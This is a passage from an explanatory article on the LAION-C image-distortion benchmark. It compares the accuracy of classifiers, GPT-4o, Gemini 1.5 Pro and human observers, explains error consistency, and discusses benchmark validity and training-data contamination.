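| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Best classifier | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
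| Glitched | 20.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 29.1% | 35.7% |

The best classifiers roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and did far better on the other three. ResNet-50 did much worse than the average person on all six. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people.

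The comparison somewhat favours the models. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" on each was the best of six or seven students, while the best classifier came from a much larger group. Each student did 300 trials per distortion, which gives a score near 55% a standard error of about 3 points, so the small differences on the first three distortions mean little.

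The large lead on Stickers and Geometric Shapes may partly come from the backgrounds. LAION-C distorts ImageNet photographs but doesn't change which backgrounds go with which objects. Classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet have learned these associations, so a visible strip of water, though a spurious cue, can help them identify a hidden boat. Li and colleagues think some models use what remains of the background when stickers cover nearly everything. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the object.

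To compare the mistakes of people and models, Li and colleagues used error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so p_e is 52%. If they are both right or both wrong on 70% of the pictures, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A κ of 1 would mean they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

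The κ values ranged from 0 to 0.4 in the main text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. This is plausible, but each student saw different pictures, so the experiment can't show how often two people make the same mistakes. If people also disagree a lot on such badly distorted pictures, a κ of 0.4 may be quite high.

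### Models that answer in words

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, are multimodal language models, which accept pictures and text and reply in words. Li and colleagues tested them on 48,000 of the distorted images. They gave the models a list of the 16 categories with a few written examples of each, warned that some pictures might be unrecognisable, and required a one-word answer.

GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person (47.0%) but well below the best EVA model (67.5%). Developers had fine-tuned the EVA model on ImageNet, the source of the photographs, so its lead isn't purely due to robustness. Like the classifiers, the two language models did best on Luminance Checkerboard. Both did worse than the average person on Mosaic and Glitched.

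Some of their mistakes came at the lowest level of distortion. Gemini labelled a chair under the mildest mosaic as fruit and gave its red and green colours as the reason. When GPT-4o was wrong on Stickers, it typically named something shown on the stickers. Li and colleagues collected the models' reasons for such answers, and many describe details that aren't in the picture, such as wings or facial features. These reasons are a poor guide to the cause of a mistake, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation for an answer it reached in some other way.

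Both models have since had successors, so their scores reflect models available in 2024. A camera is also unlikely to produce the distortions they were tested on. Li and colleagues offer LAION-C as a stand-in for unforeseen conditions, and support it with comparisons to other benchmarks and to human performance. To show that it predicts performance in use, researchers would have to compare models' LAION-C scores with their accuracy in real snow or on damaged cameras, for example. Good results on mosaics may not carry over to bad weather, since even results on simulated fog were poor predictors of segmentation in real fog.

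### When the training data is secret

The experiments that removed images from LAION were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI didn't release CLIP's original training set, so outside researchers can't repeat Radford and colleagues' search for duplicates. When a model's training images are secret, outside researchers can't establish whether a test picture is out of distribution.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model fails on glitched photographs that people can recognise, it has a weakness, whether or not it trained on such pictures. If it succeeds, it may have generalised, or it may have trained on thousands of similar pictures. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to use the model on pictures like these, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict how the model will handle untested conditions.

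Researchers can rule out some explanations without seeing a model's training data. Photographs taken after that data was collected can't be in it, which is why ObjectNet was a fair test of CLIP in this respect. Their styles may still be familiar, and new photographs of common objects will resemble many old ones.

Researchers can also study a model trained on open data in place of OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this by training CLIP on LAION. Their results show what CLIP's training method produces with that dataset. How far they apply to OpenAI's model depends on how similar the two datasets are, which outsiders can't measure.

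A new artificial distortion gives more protection than new photographs, because a researcher can invent one after the model's release. But the photographs underneath also have to be new. LAION-C distorts ImageNet validation images, which have been on the web for years, often alongside their labels. A model that has memorised some of them may need only a few undistorted details to produce the right answer. The protection is also temporary, because Li and colleagues published LAION-C for anyone to download. They asked developers not to train on it, but if a company keeps its training set secret, nobody outside can check whether it complied.
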